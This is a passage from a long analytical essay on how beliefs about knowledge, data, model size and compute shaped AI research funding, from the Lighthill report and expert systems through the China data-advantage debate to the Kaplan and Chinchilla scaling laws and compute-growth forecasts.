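The combinatorial explosion probably did not decide the matter. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, and that Lighthill had believed throughout a long career that the best research stayed close to practical problems. Howe, who worked at Edinburgh, blames feuding among its senior AI researchers, which the council knew about. The council also worried about the cost of American computers. Edinburgh's Donald Michie wanted to import a DEC System 10. His overriding reason, he explained in the volume by Lighthill and colleagues, was access to the software that American laboratories had written for it, so this was not mainly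 a request for more compute.

John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of the field, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work was finding ways around it. But his view of what AI needed next was close to Lighthill's. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* predicted that master-level chess would require programs to recognise the patterns that strong players see, in addition to searching better. McCarthy had bet £250 that computers would play much better by 1978, and he lost.

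### Knowledge as the source of power

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who helped create DENDRAL, drew a much more hopeful conclusion from the same observation. If a program's power came more from its knowledge than from its reasoning, then researchers should give programs more knowledge. In the 1980s, the belief that had helped justify cuts in Britain became a reason to spend money.

The product was the expert system, a collection of if–then rules taken from human specialists, with a program to chain them together. Some were useful, such as XCON, which helped the computer maker DEC configure customers' orders. But writing the rules took a lot of work. The 475 rules in MYCIN, a medical system of the early 1970s, took twenty person-years to write.

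Japan's trade ministry made the most ambitious bet on logic. Its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, ran for about ten years and cost more than ¥50 billion. The ministry planned to build parallel computers for logical deduction from large stores of knowledge. The project drew on Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules, and Howe says that Edinburgh's version of Prolog strongly influenced the project. The planners measured speed in logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one step of matching a question against a rule. Good machines of the time managed up to about 100,000 inferences per second, and the target was between 100 million and 1 billion.

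By 1992 the project had machines with hundreds of processors that passed 100 million inferences per second, the bottom of its target range. But the machines had few uses, and ordinary workstations were improving quickly. Part of the problem was the measure, which tracks how fast a machine draws conclusions from its rules but ignores whether the rules are adequate or the conclusions useful. And if ten rules could apply at each step of an argument, a machine a thousand times faster can search only three steps deeper in the same time.

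The US government used the Japanese project to win support in Congress for a programme of its own. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on chips, parallel computers, robot vehicles, speech recognition and expert systems. Its planners thought that a lack of computing power had held expert systems back. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, quotes the targets:

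| | Existing systems, 1983 | Programme target |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in an expert system | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Rules applied per second | 50–100 | 12,000 |

The planners also promised a computer capable of a billion FLOP per second by 1992.

The programme delivered the hardware but not the general-purpose expert system. It helped to establish parallel computing, and its chip-making service turned researchers' designs into working chips within two months, for a few hundred dollars each. But after four years DARPA was preparing to end its contracts with the two companies developing the expert system. At MYCIN's pace, writing 30,000 rules would have taken nearly 1,300 person-years, however fast the processors were, and nobody had a theory of how to organise so many rules. DARPA was right that AI was short of compute, but it relied on a method that couldn't do much with more of it.

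Even the programme's software work had value. Roland and Shiman report that DART, a planning system, saved the Defense Department more money in the first Gulf War than all of Strategic Computing had cost. DART was a specialised tool, the kind of system Lighthill had expected to succeed.

Cyc was the most direct test of Feigenbaum's belief. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American companies, on the theory that expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense. His team planned to enter common-sense facts by hand until Cyc had enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. By 1995 they had spent about 100 person-years and entered around a million statements, or about 10,000 per person-year, compared with 24 for MYCIN. Even if most of these statements were much simpler than a medical rule, Cyc held far more knowledge than anything Strategic Computing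 had aimed for, and it still could not learn the rest by reading. A million statements may have been too few, but nobody could say how many would be enough.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It used special chips to examine up to 200 million positions a second. Its evaluation function covered about 8,000 features of a position. Grandmasters helped tune this function and prepare the machine's opening moves.

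Lighthill's description of a chess program, in which people supply the judgement and the machine supplies the speed, fits Deep Blue fairly well. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reads the same match in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) as a victory for "massive, deep search" over attempts to build in a human understanding of chess.

The better reading depends on the comparison. If programs in the early 1970s examined 1,000 positions a second, Deep Blue was 200,000 times faster, enough for about seven extra moves of look-ahead by the earlier arithmetic. Most of the improvement over those 25 years probably came from this extra look-ahead. Lighthill was right that each additional move requires a great deal of compute, but he did not see how much a few more moves would improve play.

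An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov by 4 games to 2 in 1996. Before the 1997 rematch, IBM roughly doubled the number of chess chips and enlarged the evaluation function from about 6,400 features to 8,000. Doubling the speed lets the program look only about 0.4 of a move further ahead, so the added chess knowledge may well have mattered more than the added speed. Luck may have mattered too, since each match lasted only six games.

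AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, weakens the case for both human chess knowledge and raw search speed. It started with only the rules and learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. The heavy computation took place during training instead, when AlphaZero used thousands of specialised chips to generate its practice games.

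### Compute as the missing ingredient

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, had argued since the 1970s that AI was mainly short of computing power. In a 1998 version of the argument, Moravec began with the retina, which processes about a million image points ten times a second. Matching the work on each point takes a computer roughly 100 instructions, so a retina is worth about

10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

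The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴. Yet Moravec estimated that most AI programs from 1960 to 1990 ran at about 10⁶. Computers became far cheaper over those decades, but laboratories used the savings to buy smaller machines for more people, so the compute available to each program hardly grew.

The estimate for the whole brain is very rough, because it assumes that all brain tissue does as much work as the retina. But the argument is convincing for vision and robotics. Lighthill had been discouraged by how much computer time a robot needed to tell simple objects apart. More than a decade later, Strategic Computing's robot vehicles were still limited to small black-and-white images, because the vision software needed too much computing power to handle anything better.

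Sutton turned this into a general rule. Researchers build their own knowledge into programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough comes later from search or learning, which keep improving as compute gets cheaper. Besides chess, Sutton cites Go, computer vision and speech recognition. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Strategic Computing's record fits this pattern, since statistical speech recognition was one of its successes and hand-written rules were its great disappointment.

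One objection is that the rule is much easier to apply in hindsight. The planners in Tokyo and Washington expected enormous increases in compute, whereas Sutton says that most researchers worked as if it would stay constant. The planners paid for those increases and largely got them, but chose methods that could not use them. A preference for general methods would not have helped much in 1973 either, because the obvious general methods then were theorem provers and all-purpose problem solvers, which the combinatorial explosion had defeated. A funder could have backed learning instead, but the best-known learning machine was the perceptron, which looked unpromising by then.

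Another objection is that the winning methods contained plenty of human design. *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks's reply to Sutton, gives the example of convolution, the human-designed structure behind AlexNet. Sutton grants that modern vision systems have convolution built in, but treats it as a small exception. The exception looks larger given the later finding that the transformer, also a human invention, accounts for much of the measured progress in language models. A narrower version of Sutton's rule still holds, which is that the most valuable human ideas are those that gain from more compute.

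Even generous support for neural networks after 1969 would not have produced modern image recognition, because no research budget at the time could have bought enough compute. The fastest computer of 1969, the CDC 7600, cost about $5 million and performed around 10⁷ FLOP per second. It would have taken about 1,600 years to train AlexNet.

The computers of 1969 were, however, fast enough to train some smaller networks. The digit reader that Yann LeCun and colleagues described in 1989 had 64,660 connections and was trained on 167,693 examples, counting repeats. At six FLOP per connection per example, its training took about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which the CDC 7600 could have done in under two hours. Researchers in 1969 lacked a few thousand labelled digits and a good way to train several layers, and continued funding might have produced both. The overreaction to *Perceptrons* may have delayed this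 kind of network by a decade or more.

By 1997 a government could also afford the compute for much larger networks. The US Department of Energy had just installed ASCI Red, a supercomputer for simulating nuclear weapons. It cost about $55 million, roughly a twentieth of what Strategic Computing had spent. At its full speed of 10¹² FLOP per second, it could have done AlexNet's training calculations in about six days, but nobody yet had a million labelled photographs to train on.

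## The belief that data would decide the AI race

The web soon supplied the examples that researchers had lacked in 1997. By 2001 it held hundreds of billions of words, yet most language researchers still compared their methods on collections of a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill, who worked at Microsoft, wanted a better grammar checker that could tell when a writer had confused "then" and "than". In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they trained each of four simple learning methods, including a perceptron, on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task.

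All four methods kept improving, and each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by about the same amount. In one set of results, the error rate for choosing between "then" and "than" fell from 3.8% after a million words to 1.2% after a billion. For "among" and "between", it fell from 18.2% to 9.8%. On average, each tenfold increase removed roughly a fifth to a third of the errors. Banko and Brill suggested that the field put more effort into collecting labelled text and less into comparing methods on small collections.

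This task needs no hand labeling, because any well-edited text already contains the right word. To test what happens without that advantage, Banko and Brill also let their program label most of the text itself. Its accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million.

Eight years later, Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) made the case more broadly in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, reporting that "simple models and a lot of data" consistently beat elaborate models with less data. They attributed the success of speech recognition and machine translation to the huge number of examples people create by transcribing and translating every day for their own purposes. But programs that analyse grammar had no such supply, because people don't routinely diagram sentences.

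### Kai-Fu Lee's argument

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and computer scientist who had run Google's business in China, applied the idea to whole countries. People had called data "the new oil" since about 2006, and Lee called China the new Saudi Arabia because it had so much data.

The belief that data would decide the AI race had a plausible argument behind it. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee wrote that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, needs computing power, talent and data. Once a company has competent engineers, he argued, getting more data helps it more than hiring a genius. The main methods were public, and Chinese internet companies could still buy the same chips as American ones. If rivals have the same methods and chips and similar engineers, the one with more data should build the better product. That product then attracts more users, who generate more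 data.

In the Council on Foreign Relations talk *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee said a Chinese company might have about ten times as much data as its American equivalent. It might have three to four times as many users and, because of phones, record three to four times as much about each of them. An earlier paper by Lee and the analyst Paul Triolo had estimated that Chinese people paid by phone 50 times as much as Americans, according to Axios' *New paper* (2017).

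Going by Banko and Brill's results, ten times the data would remove a fifth to a third of a product's errors. That is a real commercial advantage over a rival using the same method, but a better method could easily cancel it out.

Lee had some evidence. Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that by 2018 the most valuable companies in speech recognition, computer vision and machine translation were Chinese. The Harvard economist David Yang and colleagues provided better evidence. They found that among Chinese facial-recognition companies with government contracts, those whose contracts gave them more surveillance video went on to develop more commercial software. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* reported a bolder forecast from Lee, that China could overtake the United States in business AI in as little as two years.

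Lee's argument depended on the assumption that no second breakthrough on the scale of deep learning was coming. He acknowledged that this assumption "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead if it was. The transformer had appeared in 2017, the year before his book was published.

### Early objections

The economist Preston McAfee had worked at Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, which all had plenty of data. In *Review of AI Superpowers*, he agreed with Lee about web search, where users' interests change constantly and the company with the most queries notices first. News data loses half its value in less than a day, but a labelled photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge stays useful for decades, so a company can catch up by collecting enough such photographs. McAfee also argued that if China was so unusual a market that American companies could hardly succeed there,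 as Lee thought, then Chinese data should be of little use for selling products anywhere else.

Matt Sheehan, a China analyst at the think tank MacroPolo, questioned whether China had more data at all. In MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), Sheehan compared the two countries on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Meaning | Ahead in 2019 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | number of users | neither | WeChat had 1.1 billion users, mostly in China; Facebook had 2.3 billion worldwide |
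| Depth | how much the data covers of each person's life | China | people used phones for meals, bicycles and appointments |
| Quality | accuracy and consistent storage | United States | American hospitals and companies had digitised more of their records |
| Diversity | range of people and languages | United States | American platforms had users all over the world |
| Access | data from public spaces | China | cities shared camera footage with companies |

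Sheehan called these ratings fairly subjective, but even if every one is wrong, the comparison shows why a single total is misleading. A system trained on a billion Chinese faces may do badly in Ethiopia or Norway.

CSET went further in a paper on military AI. *Messier than Oil* argued that countries have data advantages only in particular applications, and that the advantage goes to whoever first has clean, labelled data ready for training. China's access to commercial data would therefore do little for its weapons. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and the Chinese search company Baidu, made a similar point about industry to Fortune (2021). He said that a large set of economic data doesn't help a factory find defective parts, and that nobody has a million pictures of scratched smartphones.

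Lee had made a similar point in the Council on Foreign Relations talk, describing deep learning as a method for a "single domain", such as recognising faces or choosing advertisements. The tenfold estimate compared two companies making the same product. People turned it into a claim about national power by adding up data from different products, though most of that data was useless outside the product it came from.

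### What governments did with the idea

Opponents of privacy law in the United States could use the claim to support their case. Schneier on Security's *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (2019) describes the conventional story of the time, that American privacy limits would let a Chinese surveillance state win. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had told senators in April 2018 that American companies needed room to innovate in face recognition or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* reported a warning from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, that the "myth" of China's data advantage was helping the case against privacy regulation. The argument also had academic support. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), discussing Yang's research, suggested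 that very strong data protection might deprive young AI companies of the data they need.

It is much harder to show that the argument stopped a law. The most successful federal privacy bill of those years, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, passed its House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022. It then stalled, mainly over whether it should override stronger state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. Those disputes are older than the AI race and would probably have blocked the bill even if nobody had raised competition with China.

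Congress did act on foreign investment in August 2018, when it passed a law letting the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) review even minority stakes in companies that hold sensitive personal data. Under the rules that followed, the data usually had to cover more than a million people. In 2019 CFIUS pressed the Chinese owner of Grindr, a gay dating app, to sell it. But the main worry was that a foreign government could blackmail or track Americans, and the law passed a month before Lee's book came out. A 2024 executive order restricting bulk sales of Americans' data did mention that the data could help rival countries develop AI, but it was still mainly meant to prevent spying. Both policies would make sense even if personal data were useless for training AI.

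The belief had more influence in Europe. In its data strategy of February 2020, the European Commission stated that AI systems need data for training, and it planned nine shared "data spaces" in fields such as health, farming and manufacturing. American platforms already held most consumer data, so the Commission hoped European companies could lead in industrial data instead. It expected combined investment of €4–6 billion, and two major laws on data sharing followed. But the strategy was also about competition and the single market, so the EU would probably have adopted some of it anyway.

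China's government went furthest in acting on the belief that data is a source of power, and it started before Lee's book. Its first data exchange, a marketplace where organisations buy and sell datasets, opened in Guiyang in 2015. The five-year plan of 2016 called data a "basic strategic resource". In April 2020 the leadership made data an official factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) recounts. AI was only one of the leadership's reasons, alongside higher productivity, better intelligence and more control over what private companies did with their data.

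### The test of language models

Lee's argument depended on AI companies getting their data from their users, but language models could be trained without it. They learn to predict the next word in a text, and even detailed records of noodle deliveries and bicycle rides were of little help with that. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it had hardly any consumers to collect data from. It used text from the public web, much of it from Common Crawl, a free archive that developers in Beijing could download as easily as developers in San Francisco.

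The web has far more text in English than in Chinese. English makes up 43.2% of Common Crawl and Chinese 5.2%, according to Hot Air's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025). That ratio of about eight to one is close to the reverse of Lee's tenfold estimate. Much Chinese writing is also in closed apps such as WeChat, where web crawlers can't reach it. Roach (2023), an economist at Yale, added that language models benefit from a free flow of ideas, which left China's leaders with a dilemma over censorship. The abundance of English text gives American developers little advantage, however, because Chinese developers can train on it too.

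Data was as important to language models as Banko and Brill would have predicted. It didn't decide the race, because every serious competitor could get nearly the same data, just as all of AlexNet's rivals had ImageNet. To predict who would lead, governments needed to ask which input was scarce for some developers and plentiful for others. Buchanan had already urged Washington to focus less on data and more on compute.

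Lee's argument still holds for the products that the book was mostly about. Recommendation systems, advertising and face recognition learn from users or cameras, so a company with more of them has an advantage. The mistake was to extend the argument to AI in general.

### Running out of public text

The success of public text raised a new worry that developers would use it all up. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In 2024, they estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The new forecast was later because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to train models about as well as books and scientific papers, and because models could read the same text several times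 with little loss.

By the summer of 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had written that leading developers had "largely exhausted" the open web. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says they have used most or all publicly available data. This may well be true of the best text, but the evidence is thin. The Commission cites the 2024 forecast itself, a study of websites that block crawlers, and an article about synthetic data, none of which measured what developers had used by 2026.

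Published figures suggest that plenty of text remained, at least until recently. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, which is 5% and 12% of the estimated stock. But developers discard most web pages as repetitive or badly written, so the text they still want may be running out much faster than the total. Websites also restrict the use of their text. In the study of websites that the Commission cites, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that new restrictions had closed off at least 28% of the most important sources in one widely used dataset in a single year.

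The forecast has held up reasonably well so far, since 2026 is only the start of its range. But many people concluded from it that AI progress would stall once the text ran out, and that conclusion has not held up. Developers now rely more on synthetic text and on reinforcement learning, which need less human writing. In 2019, Sheehan had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing forerunner of AlphaZero, and thought that if such methods spread, user data would become less valuable while advanced chips and research talent became more valuable. A shortage of human text therefore increases the advantage of whoever has the most compute.

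### China's market for scarce data

A shortage of public text also makes private data more valuable, which is the best argument that data could still help decide the AI race. Millidge's case that better data explains most algorithmic progress supports this, since much of that data came from paid experts. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that the scarce data is now in business records, paywalled databases, and measurements from factories and robots. It thinks China's data policy targets these sources.

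The results so far are mixed at best. The four largest exchanges, in Guiyang, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing, together traded about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) in 2023. That is around 5% of China's data market, which is estimated at more than 200 billion yuan a year. The Commission also gives a figure of about 20% for all official exchanges in 2024, but that includes deals that companies made elsewhere and only registered with an exchange. It warns that the trading figures are often ambiguous or contradictory.

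Many datasets on the local exchanges are also duplicates or of low quality, and 85% of the data on open government platforms was incomplete in 2023. China's big technology companies have the most valuable data but mostly keep it to themselves, because they see it as a competitive advantage and remember the government's crackdown on them after 2020.

Treating data as capital has had some odd effects. Since January 2024, Chinese companies have been able to record data as an asset on their balance sheets, initially valued at what it cost to produce. By March 2026, 417 unlisted companies had done so. More than 300 of them belonged to local governments, which had good reason to make their finances look healthier. Some of the companies borrowed against their data. By May 2026, investors had bought 20 billion yuan of securities backed by data assets, although most of these securities relied on other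 income for repayment. Regulators stopped approving new ones in June 2026, partly because local governments were using them to get around limits on debt. A dataset can be expensive to produce and still be useless for training a model, so a high book value is weak evidence of a country's strength in AI.

The sheer volume of a country's data is also a poor measure of its value for AI. China's data agency reported in 2025 that the country had built more than 500 petabytes of "high-quality datasets". At about four bytes per token, Epoch AI's 300 trillion tokens of public text would take up only 1.2 petabytes. China's total is some 400 times larger, presumably because it consists mostly of images, video and sensor readings. That doesn't mean China has 400 times as much useful data for training a language model. The agency is also promoting a more useful standard, which grades a dataset partly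 on whether it measurably improves a model.

Some Americans want to respond in kind. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that chips may be less scarce over the next five years than over the last five, and that policy should focus on securing high-quality datasets, including through trade deals. The Commission suggests that Congress consider a national data strategy and require federal agencies to list and value the data they hold. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* objects that the United States is already copying China's centralised approach, which puts privacy and democratic accountability at risk. A list of federal datasets seems worthwhile either way, since it would cost little and would not commit anyone to merging them.

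China's strongest claim to a data advantage is now in robotics. Robots can't learn to fold cloth or fit a cable from web pages alone, and no dataset like Common Crawl exists for physical movement. China has an enormous manufacturing base that already uses many robots. It has also opened state-funded centres in Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere where people teach robots by demonstration, and the retailer JD has launched an exchange for robot data. The value of this data again depends on how well it transfers. China's factories could give it something close to the advantage that Lee described if their recordings help many kinds of robots with many tasks, and if the companies running them agree to share what they record. If recordings from one robot arm help only that model of arm on that assembly line, China will have thousands of small datasets and no general lead.

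## Model size, scaling laws and research funding

Some observers focused on how many internet users China had, while others focused on how many parameters a model had. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3, which was far better, had 175 billion in 2020. Developers liked to publish the number and journalists could easily compare it, so for about two years it was the main measure of language models. It also seemed to have scientific support.

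### Two scaling laws

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to choose between a large model that sees little text and a smaller one that sees more. By the 6ND rule, doubling the parameters means halving the training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues looked for the best split by training transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. With C for training compute, N for parameters and D for tokens, they found that the best split was

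N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

so most new compute should go into a larger model. In their fits, a model got most of the benefit of extra training steps early on, while extra parameters kept helping. It therefore paid to build a very large model and stop training it well before its loss levelled off. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that researchers usually trained smaller models for longer than this, and put it down to hardware constraints.

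Two years later a team at DeepMind got a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split in three ways. The exponents came out at 0.46 to 0.50 for size and 0.50 to 0.54 for data, or in round numbers

N ∝ C^0.5 and D ∝ C^0.5

This is the Chinchilla law, named after the model DeepMind built to test it. If a developer gets 100 times more compute, the two laws recommend:

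| | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 100^0.73 ≈ 29 times more | 100^0.27 ≈ 3.5 times more |
| Chinchilla | 100^0.5 = 10 times more | 100^0.5 = 10 times more |

The gap between Kaplan's and Chinchilla's optimal model sizes widens as compute grows. With 10,000 times the compute, the optimal model has about 830 times as many parameters under Kaplan's law and 100 times as many under Chinchilla's.

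Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss itself:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on too little text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-analysis that corrected small errors in the original fit, estimates the exponents α and β at 0.35 and 0.37. Because the exponents are so close, the two penalties shrink at about the same rate, and it is best to increase size and data together.

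DeepMind already had a large model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For the test, it used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. With the corrected constants, the formula gives these penalties:

| | Too few parameters | Too little text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.182 |
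| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 |

Gopher's developers had put most of their compute into reducing the penalty that was already smaller. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four. It also took much less compute to run.

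The comparison involved one pair of models, which also differed in a few other ways, including the rule for adjusting parameters. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, which may have included more of the test material, although Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to tests where they thought this was less of a concern. Other groups have since confirmed that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

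### Why Kaplan's fit was off

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then fixed its problems one at a time. Their initial exponent for model size was about 0.85, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

The largest error was that Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, which form the table that turns tokens into numbers, or the matching calculation at the end that turns numbers back into tokens. These hardly matter in a large model, but the final calculation was about 90% of the compute in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained. Leaving it out made tiny models appear to use much less compute than they did, so they seemed to be the best choice for small budgets. The best size then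 appeared to start lower and climb faster than it really did. Counting this compute reduced the exponent to about 0.70.

The next problem was the warmup, a period at the start of training when the software makes only small adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues used the same 3,000-step warmup for every model, which took about 1.6 billion tokens. The smallest models needed fewer tokens than that for their whole training, so completing the warmup meant training them for longer than was ideal. This made the ideal amount of text look too high at small scale and seem to grow too slowly after that. A shorter warmup for smaller models brought the exponent down to 0.60. Tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size brought it to between 0.50 and 0.52, in line with Chinchilla.

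Hoffmann and colleagues had instead thought that Kaplan's law failed mainly because the schedule for lowering the learning rate did not match the length of each training run. Porian and colleagues found that fixing this moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. So Hoffmann's team had the right law but was mostly wrong about why Kaplan's had failed.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy between the two laws to Kaplan's omission of embedding parameters and the small scale of the experiments. By the paper's formula, embeddings make up 83% of all parameters in a model with one million non-embedding parameters, half at ten million, and under 5% at one billion. Kaplan's models started at 768 non-embedding parameters, so omitting embeddings distorted much of the range. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than any model used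 in the fit.

Kaplan and colleagues were right about the more important claim, that more compute reliably makes language models better. But they misjudged how to divide that compute between model size and data, and the error grew as developers applied their scaling law further from the original experiments.

### The parameter race

Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) explain that they were continuing a trend, because larger models had brought such impressive improvements. Its training data did not grow with it:

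| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens the Chinchilla law recommends at about that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.7 trillion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.9 trillion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 11 trillion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

By the 6ND rule, Megatron-Turing used almost 1.5 times as much training compute as Chinchilla. Chinchilla still beat it on three of the four common-sense tests where Hoffmann and colleagues had scores for both models.

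Kaplan's law is only partly to blame. Megatron-Turing used about 2.7 times the training compute of GPT-3. Scaling up GPT-3 to that compute with Kaplan's exponents would have produced a model with about 365 billion parameters, trained on about 390 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia instead built a much larger model and trained it on less text than GPT-3 was trained on. They apparently pursued size for its own sake, or at least for the engineering experience.

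The waste was also fairly small and private. Nvidia trained the model on its own supercomputer, Selene. The compute would have cost about $4.5 million at the cloud prices in *AI and Compute*, a CSET paper by Lohn and Musser (2022), and perhaps three times that in practice.

More public money was involved in China. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Feng's *US-China tech war*, in the South China Morning Post, reported that the government-funded institute had surpassed Google and OpenAI, citing Wu Dao's lead over Google's 1.6 trillion parameters. VentureBeat's *China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap* quoted BAAI's chair, Zhang Hongjiang, as saying that "the way to artificial general intelligence is big models and big computer", and took the release as a sign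 of how much work the United States had to do.

The comparison with GPT-3 meant very little. Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts design, so unlike GPT-3 it used only some of its parameters at a time. It was also a series of separate models for language, images and other tasks, according to *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), which notes that no paper clearly describes a model with 1.75 trillion parameters.

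Ding and Xiao's figures for other Chinese models show how easily the parameter count could rise without a matching rise in training compute. Alibaba released a version of its M6 model with one trillion parameters in May 2021 and another with ten trillion in October. Each had an estimated training compute of 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2% of GPT-3's. Huawei's PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but its team stopped training it after 40 billion tokens, and Ding and Xiao think a shortage of compute hurt its performance. Even so, Ding and Xiao suggest using the parameter count as a rough guide to a model's quality.

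The Beijing government gave BAAI 340 million yuan ($53.3 million) in 2018 and 2019. That money can't have been a response to Kaplan's law, which was published in January 2020, and it funded an institute rather than a particular model. State bodies also supplied computing power. Peng Cheng Lab, sponsored by a provincial-level government, helped Baidu train a model with 260 billion parameters. A national supercomputer in Wuxi trained BaGuaLu, a 14.5-trillion-parameter model that its developers called "brain-scale". It is fair to criticize the use of public machines to set size records, but no one has published what that computing time cost.

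The institute itself was probably a good investment. The South China Morning Post has since reported that people have long called it the cradle of China's language-model research, and that users have downloaded its open models more than 47 million times. Ding and Xiao report that the race for size eased after Chinchilla. BAAI's next model family, Wu Dao 3.0, was much smaller, although Dilmegani, in *Wu Dao 3.0*, cites American chip restrictions as one reason.

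Developers now often train models on well over Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 37 tokens per parameter. The 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's guidance was trained on almost 870. A low parameter count, like a high one, is therefore a poor indicator of a model's quality.

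### The forecast that compute growth would stall

Other analysts tracked compute directly, which was a better measure but hard to forecast. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known by its original title, "AI and Compute", reported that the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since AlexNet, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI thought this growth could continue for several more years, since the largest runs used hardware that cost only millions of dollars and the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It advised governments to consider more funding for academic AI research, because some of it was becoming so expensive.

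According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings.

Lohn and Musser took this up in January 2022 and calculated what continued growth would cost. At the cloud prices of the time, the trend implied a single training run costing:

- more than $450 million by the end of 2021
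- as much as the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, by May 2023
- more than the entire US economy produces in a year by June 2026

Cheaper chips would not help much. Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. By the end of 2025, one model would also need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They called getting thousands of chips to work together without congestion arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

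They concluded that progress would depend more on better methods and on applications, so governments should concentrate on attracting and training researchers "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power". They recommended more spending on computer science education and more visas for AI researchers.

Lohn and Musser were right that the trend in training compute would not continue. It implied that by the end of 2021 a model would be trained with just over a million petaFLOPS-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, used only about 440,000.

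But compute kept growing very fast. An estimate from 2024 that Gundlach and colleagues cite put growth for notable models at 4.1-fold a year. Over four years the two rates give

3.4-month doubling: 2^(48/3.4) ≈ 18,000 times

4.1-fold a year: 4.1⁴ ≈ 280 times

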